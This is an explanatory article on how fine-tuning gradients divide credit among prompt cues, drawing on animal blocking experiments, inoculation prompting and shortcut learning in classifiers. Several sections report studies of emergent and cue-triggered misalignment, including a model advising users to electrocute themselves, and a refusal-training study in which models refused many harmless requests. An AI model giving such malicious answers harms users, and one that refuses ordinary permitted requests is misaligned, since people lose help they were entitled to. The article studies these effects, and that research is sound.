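# How gradient descent assigns credit among prompt features that already predict an output

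## The question and how it can be tested

Developers shape a language model's behaviour by training it on example answers. Often something in the prompt already makes the example answer likely. Suppose a developer has a few thousand maths questions with answers in Spanish, and puts the sentence "You always speak in Spanish." in front of every question before training. The model would mostly have answered these prompts in Spanish even without training, because it follows instructions. Training still changes its weights somewhat. The question is which language the model will answer in when the developer removes the sentence.

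A model trained to answer in Spanish on prompts that request Spanish might keep answering in Spanish out of habit when the request is removed. It might also go back to English, if training changed only how it responds to requests for Spanish. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in *Inoculation Prompting*, and the model answered in English. Both results are consistent with the training data, so the explanation has to come from how gradient descent, the standard training procedure, distributes its changes to the model. The question matters more when the training answers contain, for example, deliberately insecure code, and the developer does not want a model that behaves maliciously everywhere.

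A *prompt feature*, or cue, is anything in the input that the model can use to predict the answer, such as an instruction, a format, or a single odd token. A *pathway* is the set of weights and activations through which one prompt feature affects the output. *Credit* is the share of a training update that goes to one pathway.

### What a training step changes

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The usual training loss is the negative log-probability of the answer, summed over its tokens:

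$$L = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ the answer's token at position $t$, and $\theta$ the model's weights. Developers commonly compute this loss on the answer alone. For example, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) masks out the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of a conversation) and the user's message. So training never pushes the model to write "You always speak in Spanish." The sentence affects training only by changing the probabilities of the answer tokens.

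The gradient is the list of slopes of this loss, one per weight, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step downhill. For a single token, the slope with respect to the correct token's score is $-(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gave it and $1-p$ is the *prediction error*. Suppose the first Spanish word of an answer has probability 0.02 without the sentence and 0.95 with it (invented numbers). The errors are then 0.98 and 0.05, so the sentence makes the slope about twenty times smaller. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) shows that changes inside the network are also proportional to the prediction error, under an approximation that treats the model as linear in its weights near the start of training. In a long answer, the first few Spanish words themselves make more Spanish likely, so most of the pressure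 towards Spanish comes from the answer's opening.

The prediction error tells you how hard training pushes on the training prompt, but not what the push does to other prompts. For that there is a formula by Ren and Sutherland, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies to the first token of an answer. After one small step on prompt $x$ with answer $y$, the log-probabilities on another prompt $x'$ change by roughly

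$$\Delta \log p(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta \, A(x') \, K(x', x) \, G(x, y)$$

The learning rate is $\eta$. $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores on the training prompt. This is again the prediction error, with an entry for every token in the vocabulary. $K$ measures how much the scores on the two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way. $A$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability.

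Now let $x$ be a maths question with the Spanish sentence and $x'$ the same question without it. A sentence that makes Spanish likely shrinks $G$. Whether it also makes $K$ small, so that the remaining update stays with the sentence, is a separate matter, and people often run the two together. (The formula covers one step only, and $K$ drifts as the weights move.)

Fine-tuning means further training of a model that already works, usually on a small dataset. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weight matrices and trains a correction to each one, which is the product of two thin matrices. Domingues and colleagues use a rank of 32, so the correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would have about 262,000 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the original. LoRA restricts the directions an update can take, but not in a way that obviously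 favours one prompt feature over another.

Everything so far describes supervised training, where the developer supplies the answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the answers, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and the update makes those with higher rewards more likely. The forum post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* shows, for a simple case, that the update to the model's score for an action is proportional to the action's probability times its advantage, which is how much its reward exceeds the current average. If one answer gets a reward of 1 and all others get 0, that product is $p(1-p)$ for the rewarded answer, where $p$ is its probability. The product is about 0.02 when $p$ is 0.02, and 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5. A prompt that makes a rare rewarded answer common therefore enlarges the average update in reinforcement learning, whereas it would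 shrink the update in supervised training. Both updates approach zero only when the answer is nearly certain.

Training is *on-policy* when the model learns from answers it produced itself under the same prompt, and *off-policy* when the answers come from another source or another prompt. Most reinforcement learning is close to on-policy. Supervised fine-tuning is usually off-policy, but it need not be. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) had models generate answers under a prompt, then fine-tuned them on those answers under the same prompt. They had to filter the answers first, removing any that contained a word starting with "a", because a model learns almost nothing from its own unfiltered output.

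Each layer of the network computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token position. A *steering vector* is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to the activations to change the model's behaviour without changing its weights. For example, a vector might make Spanish responses more likely whatever the prompt. If fine-tuning amounted to adding such a vector, little credit could go to any particular prompt feature.

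Attention carries information between positions. The model computes a query, a key and a value from the activations at each position. It compares a later position's query with the keys of earlier positions, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. The software stores the prompt's keys and values because they stay fixed while the model writes its answer. They are the only direct route from the sentence to the answer. Training can strengthen that route by changing the keys and values that the sentence produces, or by changing the queries at the answer positions. It can also leave that route unchanged and raise the scores of Spanish words in the last layers, regardless of what came before.

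### Three possible outcomes

One possibility is a **stronger pathway**, in which the update reinforces the model's existing connection between requests for Spanish and Spanish answers. A less explicit request might then be enough to get a Spanish answer, but answers to prompts without any such request would stay the same.

Another is a **general propensity**, a raised tendency to answer in Spanish whatever the prompt contains.

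The remaining possibility is that the model starts to rely on an arbitrary feature of the training prompts that previously had no connection with the answer. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this **conditionalization**. They define a behaviour as conditionalized to a pattern if, after fine-tuning, it is much stronger with that pattern than across a varied set of prompts without it. The pattern's meaning need not matter; one of their training prompts was "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." Even the Spanish sentence could work this way, as a familiar string of tokens at the top of the prompt rather than as a request.

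These outcomes can occur together, since one update changes many weights. A commenter in the forum discussion *Inoculation prompting* gives the example of training on good behaviour that follows a system prompt requesting bad behaviour. In the commenter's rough account, this training pushes the model towards behaving well in general, behaving well under that kind of prompt, and ignoring system prompts altogether. The relative strength of these three effects is an empirical question.

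### The removal test

The obvious experiment is the *removal test*, which compares the trained model's behaviour with and without the sentence. The same two measurements are also needed from before training, because the model may already have answered in Spanish when the sentence was present. A prompt's *elicitation strength* is how strongly it produces a behaviour before training.

The table below shows what each outcome predicts in clean cases. The last column assumes that the training answers share a second trait that the sentence does not mention, as in Tan and colleagues' experiment, where the Spanish answers were also in capitals.

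| What training did | Language with the sentence | Language without it | Second habit without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger pathway for requests | Spanish | English | Present |
| General propensity | Spanish | Spanish | Present |
| Conditionalization to the training prompt | Spanish | English | Absent |

If the model answers in Spanish without the sentence, that is good evidence of a general propensity. If it answers in English, the result is much harder to interpret, because a stronger pathway, conditionalization, and training that had almost no effect would all produce it. Riché and Warncke give the example of a model whose training prompts all contain "You are a malicious, evil assistant." If the model seems barely changed under a different system prompt, either the training failed to make it malicious, or it succeeded and the effect appears mainly under the original prompt.

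Putting the sentence back partly helps with this. If the behaviour is stronger than it was under the same sentence before training, the model did learn something. But with "You always speak in Spanish." the model responded in Spanish close to 100% of the time from the start, so the rate could barely rise. Log-probabilities of fixed answers can still show a change in such cases.

Distinguishing a stronger pathway from conditionalization takes a further comparison, and the capitals, the second habit in the table, provide one. If the model uses the sentence as a request for Spanish, the sentence does not explain the capitals, so they should carry over to ordinary prompts. If the model has merely tied everything in the training data to a fixed string, the capitals should disappear along with the Spanish. Another approach is to train a second model with an irrelevant sentence in the same place.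 That sentence has no existing pathway to Spanish, so if removing it also brings back English, a fixed string was enough to produce the effect. The developer can also reword the request in thousands of ways during training, which keeps the meaning without repeating a fixed string. None of these tests is conclusive. Rewording, for instance, also exposes the model to a wider range of prompts, which alone may help a habit spread.

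Wording can also vary at test time. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) evaluates models with no system prompt, with the training prompt restored, and with generic system prompts, paraphrases of the training prompt and indirect references to the persona it described. If a behaviour returns only for the exact words, that suggests it is tied to the string, while a return for paraphrases suggests it is tied to the meaning, provided the untrained model did not already show the behaviour when given those paraphrases.

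### Emergent misalignment as a measure of spread

The language of an answer is easy to identify, but many experiments on this question use a stranger measure, *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues named this effect in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding requests paired with code that contained security holes, which the users had not requested and the answers did not mention. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including advice that users electrocute themselves. Domingues and colleagues define the effect more strictly, as an increase in misaligned behaviour that is caused by fine-tuning, appears in prompts and content outside the training domain, and is not explained by a loss of ability.

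*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original experiment's rate was about 20% on eight questions that its team picked afterwards for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the original experiment found no such effect in two comparisons, training on secure code and training on insecure code that the prompt presented as educational. The educational version is relevant here because the answers are still insecure code, but something in the prompt now accounts for them.

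Training on insecure code can cause broad misalignment, but not consistently in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment after insecure-code training in all four model families it tested, two with full fine-tuning and two with rank-32 LoRA. The two open models in that study also had more than 200 billion parameters, which helps reconcile the findings. In the runs where Schreiber and Goldstein saw the effect, the models had on average acquired 93% of the insecure-coding skill before broad misalignment appeared. Further training on a narrow task may therefore be harmful even when the model has nearly learned it.

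The spread is also not uniform. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each test prompt lay from the training data in the original model's activations. The fine-tuned model's answers were less evil on more distant prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. So a "general" propensity is usually one that extends far from the training prompts but weakens with distance.

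Dubiński and colleagues call misalignment *conditional* when misaligned answers appear only with cues from the training context. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chat. Fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time, which a test using only the standard questions would have missed.

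All these percentages depend on a second language model that judges the answers, on the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned, and often on a handful of questions. A difference between two conditions measured with the same judge and questions is more trustworthy than either percentage alone.

### Explaining an answer and assigning an update

Many studies already examine which parts of an input matter to a model's output, and their use of "credit" and "attribution" can be confused with credit assignment during training. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) scores each prompt token by its influence on a generated answer, both directly and through the text the model wrote before the answer. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls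 the general problem feature attribution. These methods keep the weights fixed. Gradient-based versions measure how the output would change if the *input* changed slightly, whereas a training update depends on how the loss would change if the *weights* did.

Zhang and colleagues treat data attribution as a separate category, and it does concern training. It estimates how much each training example contributed to a later output. One simple method multiplies the example's weight gradient by the output's, much as $K$ does in the formula above. But data attribution gives the whole example a single score and does not divide that score between the Spanish sentence and the maths question that follows it.

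A feature can have a lot of either kind of credit and little of the other. Before training, the Spanish sentence may be almost the entire reason an answer is in Spanish, so the prediction error is small and the sentence's pathway may barely change. The remark about Venus has almost no influence on the answer's language at first, but after a few thousand examples that all contain it, it may have become the cue that makes the model answer in Spanish.

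## Two cues and one prediction error: blocking in animals and simple networks

In the Spanish example, each training prompt contains at least two things the model could learn from: the sentence "You always speak in Spanish." and the maths question after it. Only the sentence already predicts the answer's language. Psychologists put rats in much the same position in the 1960s, and other psychologists later explained the results with a rule that is gradient descent in its simplest form.

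### Kamin's rats

In the experiments reported in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (1967), Kamin trained hungry rats to press a bar for food, then presented warning signals while they pressed. Each signal was a noise, a light, or both, and lasted three minutes, ending with a half-second electric shock. Rats that expect a shock stop pressing, so Kamin measured learning by a suppression ratio, which is the number of presses during the signal divided by the total number during the signal and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the signal has no effect, and 0 means the rat stops pressing during the signal.

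The test was always the light by itself. The table gives the median ratio for each group of 8 to 20 rats.

| Training before the test | Ratio for the light alone |
|---|---|
| 8 trials of noise and light together | 0.05 |
| 16 trials of noise, then 8 of noise and light together | 0.45 |
| 8 trials of noise and light together, then 16 of noise | 0.25 |
| 24 trials of noise | 0.44 |

The first two groups had the same eight pairings of light and shock. But in an effect called *blocking*, the rats that already knew that the noise signaled a shock hardly reacted to the light, and reacted no more than rats that had never seen it before the test. The third group had the same trials as the second in the opposite order and learned significantly more about the light, so the amount of training does not explain the result.

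In his test, Kamin removed the cue that the animals relied on and measured what they had learned about the other cue.

In *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, Kamin then varied the procedure. Four noise trials instead of sixteen produced partial blocking, with a ratio of 0.26. Tripling the trials with both signals to 24 left the ratio at 0.45. Blocking disappeared if the rats unlearned the link between noise and shock, by hearing the noise without shocks, before the light was added. Unlearning that link afterwards did not bring back any learning about the light.

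When Kamin raised the shock from 1 to 4 milliamperes as he added the light, the rats learned about the light (0.14). When the shock was 4 milliamperes from the start, the light was blocked again (0.36). He concluded that a rat may learn about a signal only when the shock that follows surprises it.

### One layer: the cue shrinks the error for everything

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned surprise into an equation in 1972. Each cue $i$ has a strength $w_i$, which changes after a trial by

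$$\Delta w_i = \eta \, x_i \Big(\lambda - \sum_j w_j x_j\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the cue's intensity (zero if it is absent), $\lambda$ is the target, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The Rescorla-Wagner rule uses one error for all the cues on a trial, computed from the sum of their predictions. Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026), in *PALMS*, a simulator for models of conditioning, identify this sum as the rule's innovation. Earlier rules compared the outcome with the prediction from one cue at a time, so the light would have become a full warning signal regardless of what the noise predicted.

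The equation above is a step of gradient descent on half the squared error, $L = \frac{1}{2}(\lambda - \sum_j w_j x_j)^2$, because the slope of $L$ with respect to $w_i$ is $-x_i(\lambda - \sum_j w_j x_j)$. Engineers had used the same formula since 1960, as the Widrow-Hoff or delta rule. *Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) credits Sutton and Barto with noticing in 1981 that the two rules are the same.

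Now suppose the target is 1 and the Spanish sentence starts with a weight of 0.9. The other input, a general feature present in every prompt, starts with a weight of 0. The prediction is 0.9 and the error is 0.1. Both features have intensity 1, so every step adds the same amount to both weights. Learning stops when they sum to 1, at 0.95 and 0.05. If the developer had left the sentence out, the general feature's weight would have risen to 1. On a prompt without the sentence, the model trained with it predicts 0.05, while the model trained without it predicts 1.

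The strong cue and the general feature each gained 0.05, so the strong cue did not take the credit. In a one-layer model, an established cue reduces the error for every feature in the prompt, including itself, and half of the remaining update still goes to the general feature.

### Two layers: the strong pathway takes more

Inside a deeper network, a feature affects the output through a product of weights. The smallest example gives each feature a pathway with two weights, $a$ into a hidden unit and $b$ out of it, so that the pathway's strength is $s = ab$. With both features present, the prediction is $s_1 + s_2$ and the error is $e = 1 - s_1 - s_2$. Gradient descent changes $a$ in proportion to $eb$, and $b$ in proportion to $ea$. With small steps, and with time measured in units that absorb the learning rate, the strength therefore grows at the rate

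$$\frac{ds}{dt} = b\,\frac{da}{dt} + a\,\frac{db}{dt} = e\,(a^2 + b^2)$$

If the two weights are balanced ($a = b$), then $a^2 + b^2 = 2s$ and the strength grows at rate $2es$, in proportion to itself. Since both pathways share the same error, both strengths grow by the same percentage and their ratio never changes.

Suppose the sentence's pathway starts at 0.5 and the general one at 0.05, so their sum is 0.45 short of the target of 1. In a one-layer network, both pathways grow at the same rate, and each gains half of the missing 0.45. In a two-layer network, each grows in proportion to its current strength, so the ratio between them stays at ten to one. With three balanced layers, a pathway of strength $s$ grows at the rate $3es^{4/3}$, where $e$ is the remaining error, so the ratio rises above ten to one.

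| Network | Sentence's pathway at the end | General pathway at the end | General pathway's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.725 | 0.275 | 50% |
| Two layers | 0.91 | 0.09 | 9% |
| Three layers | 0.93 | 0.07 | 3.5% |

So depth is what makes a strong pathway attract credit. The reason is that each weight's gradient contains the other weights on its path. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, derive this in general for networks where gates switch linear pathways on and off. They build on exact solutions from 2014 for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinearity between them. When several pathways could each solve the task, they race to reduce the shared error, and the fastest comes to dominate. (A related effect in trained classifiers goes by the name of gradient starvation.)

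Saxe and colleagues trained networks to connect many kinds of input with many kinds of output, and found that how fast a pathway learned depended mostly on reuse. Hidden weights used for every input-output combination learned faster than weights reserved for a single one. In tests on altered versions of two standard image datasets, the networks handled unseen combinations almost perfectly once training covered about 40% of all combinations.

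If a developer rewords the Spanish request thousands of ways, each wording is rarely reused, so its pathway gets few updates. Whatever the prompts have in common is updated every time, and that could be the meaning of the request or the maths questions.

The two-layer result also depends on whether each pathway's two weights start out equal in size. Gradient descent with small steps keeps $a^2 - b^2$ constant, so a pathway that starts out lopsided stays that way. Suppose the sentence's pathway starts at 0.5 as before, but the general pathway starts with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. The general pathway's strength is zero, but $a^2 + b^2$ equals 1 for both pathways, so they gain equally at first and end at about 0.77 and 0.23. With one layer, the same starting strengths would lead to 0.75 and 0.25. A pathway with no influence on the output can therefore gain substantial credit if one of its weights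 is already large. LoRA usually starts each correction in this lopsided state, with one thin matrix random and the other at zero.

Saxe and colleagues found that shared pathways dominated only when the initial weights were small. Networks with large random weights learned the training combinations just as well, but their internal features hardly changed and they failed on the untrained combinations. A pretrained language model fits neither description, because its weights are neither small nor random. Even if fine-tuning barely changes those weights, the two pathways need not gain equally. In the balanced example, if the factor $a^2 + b^2$ is held at its starting value, the pathways still gain in a ratio of ten to one, because the gains depend on how large the weights along each pathway were when fine-tuning began.

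### The softmax error never quite reaches zero

For a language model's softmax loss, Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives the full error as

$$G = p - e_y$$

where $p$ is the list of predicted probabilities and $e_y$ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 everywhere else. Suppose that, with the Spanish sentence in the prompt, the model gives "La" 0.95 and "The" 0.03. A training step pushes up the score of "La" with a force of 0.05 and pushes down "The" with a force of 0.03. Without the sentence the probabilities might be 0.02 and 0.90, and the forces would be 0.98 and 0.90. The sentence therefore removes most of the pressure *against English* as well as most of the pressure towards Spanish.

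With squared error, learning ends when the prediction reaches the target. With softmax, the error only approaches zero, so learning continues and blocking is less permanent. Consider a one-layer model that chooses between Spanish and English. The sentence gives Spanish a probability of 0.95, and the general feature alone gives it 0.5. Training raises both features' scores equally. Once the probability with the sentence present reaches 0.99, the model answers in Spanish with probability 0.70 when the sentence is absent. Training to 0.999 takes about twelve times as many steps and raises the probability without the sentence to 0.88.

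In this model, blocking only delays learning. Trained alone, the general feature would have reached 0.70 about nineteen times sooner. A balanced second layer would protect the general pathway much better, but a removal test could still give different results after a short run and a long run.

A few large errors elsewhere in the dataset can also matter as much as many small ones. Suppose one training prompt in twenty lacks the sentence, and the error on the first word is 0.98 for those prompts and 0.05 for the rest. The prompts without the sentence supply about half of the total error on that word (0.049 per training example, against 0.0475 from all the others). Training on them also directly changes the behaviour that the removal test measures. A small amount of training data without the cue could therefore undo much of the blocking.

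### The kernel says where the update goes

The worked examples have only two features, so one can see directly which weight changed. In a language model, the equivalent information is in the kernel $K$, which *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) separates from the error $G$.

The derivation follows a training step in order. A step on prompt $x$ changes the weights by $-\eta\, J(x)^\top G$, where $J(x)$ is the table of slopes of every token's score with respect to every weight. The scores on another prompt $x'$ then change by $J(x')$ times that, to a first approximation. The result is

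$$\Delta z(x') \approx -\eta \, \underbrace{J(x')\,J(x)^\top}_{K(x',\,x)} \, G$$

The remaining factor, $A$, subtracts the average change in score, weighted by the current probabilities, because raising every token's score equally changes nothing.

For the two-feature models, let $x$ be the prompt with the sentence and $x'$ the same prompt without it. In the one-layer model, the kernel values are $K(x,x) = 2$ and $K(x',x) = 1$, so training on $x$ changes the prediction on $x'$ by half as much as the prediction on $x$. In the balanced two-layer model with strengths of 0.5 and 0.05, $K(x,x)$ is 1.1 and $K(x',x)$ is 0.1, so the prediction on $x'$ changes by only 9% as much. These are the shares in the last column of the table above. Both models start with the same error of 0.45 and differ only in the kernel.

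In real networks, the kernel behaves like a similarity measure between inputs. Ren trained a network on handwritten digits and found that a gradient step on an image of a "4" also raised the probability of "4" for images of a "9", but barely changed it for images of a "0". The kernel's overall size changed a lot during training, but the ranking of which digits influenced which stayed fairly stable. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the same effect explains some hallucinations, where a fine-tuned model answers one question with phrases or facts from its training answer to another.

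*Discern Truth from Falsehood* measured the kernel in language models while they learned to refuse harmful requests. The training data had 1,000 such requests among 20,000 ordinary instructions. The developers intended harmful content to be the cue for refusal, but the updates also made the models more likely to refuse some harmless prompts. The kernel between harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, stayed high throughout training, and the trained models refused more than 20% of these harmless requests. In the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the probability of refusing an ordinary question about hurricanes also rose to about 10% for part of the training.

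For the Spanish sentence, the corresponding measurement would be the kernel between the same maths question with and without that sentence. The two prompts share most of their words, which gives some reason to expect a large kernel. But the pathways that produce Spanish may be active in only one of the prompts, which would make the kernel smaller for the score of a Spanish word.

### Blocking inside a transformer

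Qiao instead looked for blocking in the memory that attention builds up while a model reads its prompt. In *linear attention*, which some models use in place of softmax attention, this memory is a matrix. Each token writes an association between its key and its value into the matrix, and later tokens read from it. The simplest version adds every new association in full. A variant called DeltaNet writes only the difference between the token's value and what the memory already predicts for its key. This update matches the Rescorla-Wagner rule term for term, with the key as the cue and the value as the outcome.

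Qiao's test follows Kamin's. The sequence pairs cue A with an outcome, then A and B together with the same outcome, and finally presents B alone. A control sequence uses an irrelevant cue in the first phase. The blocking index is 1 minus the ratio of the response to B in the first sequence to the response in the control, so 0 means no blocking and 1 means a complete block. For DeltaNet's rule with perfectly separate cues, the index is exactly

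$$1 - (1-\alpha)^{p_1}$$

with $\alpha$ the write rate and $p_1$ the number of early pairings of A. With a rate of 0.3 and eight pairings, for instance, it is 0.94. The number of later pairings of A and B together drops out of the formula, just as it made no difference in Kamin's experiment whether the rats had 8 or 24 trials with both signals. For the version that simply adds associations, the index is zero.

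These results follow from algebra, but it was less obvious that they would hold in trained models. Qiao trained transformers with one or two layers to recall associations within a sequence, with no blocking experiments in the training data. In the one-layer models, the index was 0.084 with DeltaNet's rule and 0.002 with simple addition. A second test, which combined B with another cue that predicted a different outcome, gave 0.103 with DeltaNet's rule and 0.017 with addition. Ordinary softmax attention scored 0.014 on the second test, about the same as no blocking.

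The difference between the rules is clear, but 0.1 is a weak effect. One likely reason is that the theory treats A and B together as the sum of two cues, while a trained network may represent the pair differently. Even without training, the index fell from 0.942 to 0.672 when Qiao used overlapping cues and rescaled the pair to a fixed length.

Blocking can occur during fine-tuning whichever kind of attention a model uses, including the softmax attention in most large language models, because all pathways add to the same token scores and share the same prediction error. Qiao's result does not rule this out, because it concerns associations formed while reading a prompt with the weights fixed, and Qiao explicitly excludes the gradient learning of those weights. Attention weights also affect credit by setting how much of the gradient reaches each prompt token.

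### Other explanations of blocking

Kamin first thought that the familiar noise held the rat's attention, so the rat never noticed the light. He dropped this idea after looking at 153 rats on the first trial that added the light to the noise. Their median suppression ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.15 before the shock on that trial, so they had noticed the light.

The blocked rats might still have noticed the light once and then ignored it. Kamin found evidence consistent with this. When later trained with the light alone, blocked rats learned somewhat faster than rats that had never seen it (a median ratio of 0.28 against 0.38), but a single earlier trial with both signals gave the same advantage as eight. In another experiment, rats first learned that the noise meant shock. Then the noise led to a shock only when the light came with it. The light was now the only useful signal, but the rats did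 not learn to use it in 16 trials. Error correction predicts at least some learning, because noise without a shock should weaken the link between noise and shock and leave an error for the light to reduce.

In two later theories, the attention an animal pays to each cue changes with experience. In Nicholas Mackintosh's 1975 theory, animals attend to the best available predictors. In John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall's 1980 theory, they attend to cues whose consequences are still uncertain. Fixman and colleagues note that experiments support both theories, and their simulator includes a hybrid that multiplies the two kinds of attention together.

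These theories replace the single learning rate with one for each cue. In the one-layer example, the established cue starts with a weight of 0.9 and the general feature with a weight of 0. If the established cue learns nine times as fast as the general feature, as in Mackintosh's theory, the final weights are 0.99 and 0.01. If the general feature learns nine times as fast, in the spirit of Pearce and Hall, they are 0.91 and 0.09. The two-layer network resembles the Mackintosh case because $a^2 + b^2$ acts as a learning rate that is larger for stronger pathways.

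Mackintosh's theory also implies that a blocked cue should be harder to learn about later, because the animal has learned to ignore it. Kamin's rats instead learned about it faster, but they had already learned a little about it on the first trial with both signals, which may have hidden some inattention. In later eyeblink experiments, blocked rabbits learned about the light at the same rate as rabbits that had never seen it. This result favours error correction, at least for eyeblinks in rabbits.

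Another explanation is *salience*, a cue's physical strength. When Kamin trained rats on the light together with a faint 50-decibel noise, with no earlier training on either, they learned about the light (0.03) and almost nothing about the noise (0.42). The faint noise worked well enough as a warning by itself. In blocking experiments, louder noises also blocked the light more, but the rats were still learning about the faintest noise when the light was added, so these experiments don't separate the effect of loudness from that of prior learning.

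The Rescorla-Wagner rule can represent salience with the intensity $x_i$. A feature's contribution to the prediction is $w_i x_i$, which grows in proportion to $x_i^2$, so a feature with twice the intensity of another gets 80% of the credit between them. In a language model, the rough counterpart of intensity is the size of the activations a prompt feature produces. An irrelevant sentence with large activations could therefore receive a large share of the update even though it had no previous connection with the answer.

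In practice, each cue can have something like its own learning rate. Developers usually fine-tune with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients, whereas the calculations above assume plain gradient descent. If a prompt makes every gradient twenty times smaller, Adam's steps stay nearly the same size, so a small error slows learning much less than the formula suggests. Adam also weakens the advantage of strong pathways, because it moves all weights by about the same amount when gradients are steady. With these equal steps, the two-layer example that started from 0.5 and 0.05 ends at about 0.82 and 0.18, compared with 0.91 and 0.09 under plain gradient descent.

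## Classifiers that learn one feature and neglect another

Kamin's rats learned little about the light because they had already learned about the noise. Neural network classifiers often neglect a predictive feature too, even without earlier training on another one. Several features of the input predict the label from the first training step, but the finished network relies on only one. If that feature is unreliable outside the training data, the network fails there, which researchers call *shortcut learning*.

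### Gradient starvation

In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) brightened every dog picture and darkened every cat picture in a public collection of photographs, then trained a standard network to tell the animals apart. The network classified all the altered pictures correctly, including test pictures it had not seen. On the original test photographs its accuracy was 43.2%, slightly worse than guessing. The network had learned brightness instead of the animals' shapes, which were still visible in the training pictures.

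They named this effect *gradient starvation* and explained it by how frequent each feature is. Suppose every example of a class contains feature A, a fraction $f$ of them also contains feature B, and neither feature ever appears in the other class. B is then a completely reliable sign of the class. On examples with both features, one shared error drives both weights up. On the remaining examples only A's weight grows. So if A's contribution to the score starts at least $1/f$ times as large as B's, it stays that way. Meanwhile A's growth shrinks the error on the very examples that B could learn from. If training stops once the network gives examples with only A a probability of $1-\delta$, then

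$$P(\text{class} \mid \text{only B}) \le \frac{1}{1+e^{-f\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}}$$

The score from B alone is at most $f$ times the score from A alone, where $f$ is the fraction of examples that contain B. If B appears in a tenth of the examples and the network assigns 99.99% probability to the output given A alone, the score from A is 9.2 and the score from B is at most 0.92, which corresponds to a probability of 72%.

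Frequency can't be the whole explanation. When both features appear in every example, as in the Spanish prompts, $f$ is 1 and the bound allows the network to learn them equally well. In the photographs, details such as whiskers are less frequent than the brightness cue, but brightness is also far easier to compute, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of frequency from that of ease of computation.

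*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) replaced frequency with a more general notion of strength. Its simplest example has two classes of points in a plane and a two-layer network with 500 hidden units. When no straight line separates the classes, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When the points are shifted slightly so that a straight line can separate them with a margin of 0.1, the network relies on the horizontal coordinate alone, even though this puts the boundary very close to the data. Longer training, dropout, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and the Adam optimizer all failed to restore the curved boundary.

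Their theory treats the network as linear in its weights. A feature is then a direction in weight space, and its strength $s_j$ is how far the network's outputs move when the weights move along that direction. With a weight-decay penalty of size $\mu$, the network's response to feature $j$ at the end of training is

$$z_j = \frac{s_j^2}{\mu}\sum_i u_{ij}\,e_i$$

where $e_i$ is the prediction error that remains on example $i$, and $u_{ij}$ is the feature's weight in that example. The response to a feature therefore depends on the errors left on the examples that contain it. If a stronger feature of the same examples cuts those errors from 0.2 to 0.02, the response to the weaker feature is ten times smaller. Pezeshki and colleagues say that one feature starves another if making it stronger lowers the final response to the other, and they proved that this happens with two overlapping features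 of unequal strength. Weight decay makes this effect permanent, unlike the blocking in the softmax example, which only delayed learning.

Their remedy, *spectral decoupling*, penalises large output scores instead of large weights:

$$L = \sum_i \log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i\hat y_i}\right) + \frac{\mu}{2}\sum_i \hat y_i^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the label (1 or −1) and $\hat y_i$ is the network's score. The penalty stops the strong feature from pushing the network's predictions towards certainty, so some error always remains from which the network can learn weaker features.

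They tested this on handwritten digits in two colours, and the task was to separate low digits from high ones. Colour agreed with the label for 80% or 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with standard training, 68.4% with spectral decoupling, and 73.0% for a network trained on grey images. The team tuned each method on the test data, so these are best cases. The network with the penalty still learned colour, since both networks scored 9.4% on images that had colour but no digit. But it was less confident about colour, and the shape of the digit could outweigh it.

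A variant of the method also helped a network that classified celebrities' hair as blond or dark. Only 0.85% of the training photographs showed blond men. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.

### Simplicity bias

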